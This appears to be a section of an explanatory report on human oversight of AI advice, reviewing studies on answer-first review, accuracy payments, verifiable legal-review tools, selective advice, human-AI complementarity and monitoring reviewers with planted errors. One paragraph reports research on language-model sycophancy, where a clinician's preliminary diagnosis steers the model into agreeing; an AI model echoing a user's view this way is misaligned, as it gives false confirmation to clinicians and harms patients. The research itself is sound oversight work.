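Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested answer-first review with an AI whose accuracy fell during the experiment. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. All of them read that the AI had achieved 96% accuracy in validation. In the experiment, its advice was right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants classified each sound before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. The other half saw the advice before hearing the sound.

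Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes. Answering before seeing the AI's advice did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

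The answer-first group's accuracy before seeing the advice stayed about the same throughout, so they did not lack skill and must have changed correct answers to wrong ones. With only two possible answers, advice that is always wrong contradicts every doctor who is right and agrees with every doctor who is wrong. Answering first makes the contradiction obvious, but it doesn't help doctors decide whether the advice or their own answer is wrong.

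The claim of 96% accuracy made it reasonable to side with the AI. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time and assumes that their errors are independent. When they disagree, these figures give odds of 6 to 1 that the AI is right (0.96 × 0.20 against 0.04 × 0.80). If the AI's real accuracy is 50%, the odds are 4 to 1 that the doctor is right.

Repeated disagreement should eventually have made the doctors question the 96% figure, but it could also have made them question their own hearing, and they were never told which answers were correct. Those who answered first were detectably less confident in their first answers by the third block, while participants' trust in the AI did not fall detectably until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI.

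The trial's evidence that answering first did harm is weaker than its evidence that answering first didn't help. The reported standard deviations imply a standard error of about 7 points for the 13-point gap in the last block, so that gap alone could be due to chance. The significant result (p = 0.037) was that accuracy changed differently in the two groups over the four blocks. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a visual trace from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. This may have confused participants and contributed to their errors.

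Other forms of cognitive forcing may work better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people writing with an AI were less likely to rely on it uncritically when they had to examine the assumptions in its plan, and they found this no more mentally demanding. They rated a design based on what-if questions as more helpful, so choosing between the two by user ratings would have meant choosing the less effective one.

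A chatbot may also need to answer before it sees the reviewer's opinion. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a clinician's preliminary diagnosis can steer a language model, whose agreement then seems to confirm the diagnosis. The paper suggests that the clinician and the model should each record a judgement before seeing the other's, but presents this as an idea to test.

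### Paying people to be right

If reviewers accept wrong advice because checking takes effort, paying them for accuracy should help. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in three of their five experiments, which had 3,132 participants in total. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the details and the language model so that the model's answers would almost always be wrong.

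In the paid groups, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for "I don't know". In the third experiment, they received a reminder of these rules before every question.

| Third experiment | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment for accuracy | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, payment for accuracy | 41% | 27% |
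| AI available, no payment for accuracy | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, payment for accuracy | 8% | 16% |

Payment made people consult the AI less often and answer more accurately when it was available, but they still did much worse than people without access to the AI. At these rates, a paid participant with access would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for one without. The results were similar in the next experiment, where the advice appeared automatically.

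Access to the AI also made people more confident. In the second experiment, unpaid participants without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average, while those with AI rated it at 76. A reviewer who admits to being unsure can refer the case to someone else, so a model that makes reviewers feel sure could reduce referrals in cases where its advice is wrong.

The experiments don't show how people would respond to a mostly reliable model. If the advice were good, answering more questions would usually be an improvement. Participants also had little information of their own about these details, and larger payments might have had more effect.

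### Making disagreement more work

*Bias in the Loop* tested the effect of effort more directly. Participants checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Everyone could mark a figure as wrong, but some then had to type in the correct one. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more of the AI's errors but rejected fewer of its correct figures. Their accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors.

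Two review procedures can be equally accurate but leave different amounts of bias. When people override the model less, more of the remaining errors come from the model, and if those errors tend to go in one direction, more of its bias remains in the final decisions. Poland's job-centre clerks had a similar reason to accept the system's output, because changing a category meant extra work. A form that required the same entry whether people agreed or disagreed would remove this difference in effort, but the experiment did not test one.

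A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect. This was a less direct incentive than gaining or losing money on each answer. Motivation also may not have been the main problem, since participants caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions.

People with a negative view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so suspicious reviewers had an advantage. They might do worse than everyone else with a model that was right 95% of the time, so the result doesn't mean employers should recruit sceptics as reviewers.

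### Advice that reviewers can check

Another approach is to make checking easier. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County on debt cases. When a defendant doesn't respond to a claim, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and the court has to check the paperwork. Staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. Of 188 judgments the court had granted, the researchers found that it should have refused 4%, reduced the amount in 10% and required corrections first in 32%.

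The tool uses a language model to assess seven legal requirements separately. For each one, it gives a recommendation with quotations or tables from the case file, and it discards any quotation it can't find in the original. In the experiment, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the tool, and had up to ten minutes per case.

| Accuracy by requirement | Tool alone | Students alone | Students with tool |
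|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 87% | 78% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 94% | 86% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 89% | 85% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 92% | 88% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 96% | 95% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 93% | 90% | 91% |

Students with the tool were more accurate than students without it on every requirement, significantly so on the first three. They were also about 26% faster. On six of the seven requirements they did slightly better than the tool alone, although these differences could be due to chance. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students had judged correctly, but caught most of the tool's mistakes.

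The tool probably worked well because finding a date in 55 pages takes much longer than checking a highlighted one. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task. However, a highlighted date proves only that the date is in the file, not that the tool noticed a conflicting date on another page.

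Most of the improvement on the payment date came from fewer mistaken objections. In 204 reviews, unassisted students missed 3 of 32 real defects and wrongly objected about 42 times. With the tool, they missed 1 and wrongly objected about 23 times. The court itself made the opposite error, granting all 92 requests in one random sample, including six it should have refused. So the experiment may not show how the tool would change the court's decisions.

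To test for demographic bias, Worledge and colleagues changed the defendants' names in 155 cases to names that people associate with different races and genders. The tool's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. This is reassuring about names, but other details, such as addresses, could still introduce bias. Even if accuracy were equal, the tool's errors could favour creditors in one group and debtors in another. Because the researchers tested only the tool, the result doesn't show whether reviewers followed its advice equally for every group.

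### Advice only when it is likely to help

A model could also withhold advice that would probably not improve the decision. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) presents a method in which the reviewer decides first, and the model then offers advice only if the expected benefit is worth the time it takes to resolve a disagreement.

In a yes/no decision, advice can improve the result only if it contradicts the reviewer. Let q be the chance that the advice is right when the two disagree, and a the chance that the reviewer accepts it. Accepting right advice corrects an error and accepting wrong advice creates one, so

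expected gain in correct decisions = a·q − a·(1 − q) = a(2q − 1)

If reviewers accept half the advice, advice that is 90% likely to be right adds 0.40 correct decisions per disagreement, while advice that is 55% likely to be right adds 0.05. If an organisation considers each disagreement as bad as a tenth of an error, the model should give the first advice and withhold the second.

In tests on real data with simulated reviewers, selective advisers added more value than other kinds and avoided making the reviewers' decisions worse. Real reviewers might react differently, for example by taking the absence of advice as approval. Similarly, the British breast-screening readers found fewer of the cancers that the AI had failed to flag. The German screening viewer's alerts are a practical example of selective advice, but that study didn't compare them with advice on every case.

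The fairness of selective advice also depends on the data used to estimate q. If past decisions undervalued one group and the developers treated them as correct, the model would overestimate its chance of being right when it repeated that bias. It would then advise fair reviewers to change their decisions, but give no advice when biased reviewers agreed with it.

### When the model is better than the reviewer

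*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination performed 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

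In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, the AI alone was 73% accurate both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. At spotting fake reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

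Newer models have not removed this shortfall. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues found it in more recent studies, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction for studies from 2022–23, which might have suggested that the shortfall was disappearing. The default-judgment experiment is an encouraging exception. The tool did better than unassisted students on every requirement, and on most requirements the students who used it didn't reduce its accuracy.

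As a model improves, the same reviewer can go from helping to doing harm. Suppose a reviewer corrects a share c of the model's errors and wrongly changes a share f of its correct answers. If the model's accuracy is m, review improves accuracy only when

(1 − m)·c > m·f, or equivalently m < c / (c + f)

A reviewer who catches half of a model's errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct answers improves accuracy only if the model is less than about 96% accurate. Per 1,000 cases, this reviewer corrects 50 errors and adds 18 when the model is 90% accurate, but corrects 5 and adds about 20 when it is 99% accurate.

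Review can narrow a gap between groups even when it reduces accuracy. Suppose the 99% accurate model's 10 errors in 1,000 cases are all wrongful refusals of people in group B. The reviewer reverses 5 of them but wrongly refuses 20 other people, 10 in each group. Group B now has 15 wrongful refusals and group A has 10. The gap has fallen from 10 to 5, but both groups have more wrongful refusals than before the review.

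Dividing the work between a person and an AI may be better than having the person check every answer. In the 2026 update, people and AI together did better, relative to the stronger of the two working alone, when they handled different parts of a task. This was an exploratory comparison between studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

### Feedback and monitoring

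People may do badly with AI because experiments rarely let them learn when to trust it. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found only ten in which participants were told the correct answers as they went along.

Among studies in which the AI explained its advice, people working with AI outperformed the better of the person or the AI alone by an estimated 0.30 standard deviations if they received feedback on outcomes, and fell short by 0.31 if they didn't. The first estimate is uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so the pattern doesn't prove that feedback caused the improvement. Feedback would also be hard to provide where outcomes stay hidden, such as when a court detains a defendant.

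Other forms of monitoring are still mostly proposals. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers track a system's output across many patients, including by subgroup. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Price to test medical AI with minimal supervision by clinicians, then audit random samples once it is in use.

Answer-first review could help with this kind of monitoring even if it doesn't help the individual doctor. Suppose doctors alone classify 75% of heart sounds correctly and make errors unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree with the AI on 30% of sounds if it were 90% accurate, and on 50% if it were 50% accurate. A doctor who hears ten sounds might attribute a rise from three disagreements to five to chance. A hospital that pooled the first answers of 24 such doctors would see disagreements rise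 from 72 to 120 out of 240. The rise would be smaller if the doctors' judgement drifted towards the AI's, as people's judgement did in the experiments with faces.

In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) proposes testing reviewers at work with planted errors, as researchers do in experiments. An organisation would have to withdraw each planted error before anyone acted on it, and would need many of them. If reviewers caught 10 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The organisation would need about 100 planted errors per group to detect a difference between catching 70% of the errors that affect one group and 50% of those that affect another.

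An audit of overrides by group can use real cases instead, but it has to check whether the overrides were right, because reviewers can override the model equally often in two groups and still make more mistakes in one. Suppose a model flags 1,000 people in each group for a fraud investigation, and reviewers remove 200 flags in each. If 180 of the removals were correct in group A but only 100 in group B, reviewers wrongly cleared 20 people in group A and 100 in group B. To find this out, the auditor would have to investigate a random sample of the removed flags. A sample of the upheld flags would show whether reviewers had also left more innocent people under suspicion in one group than in the other.
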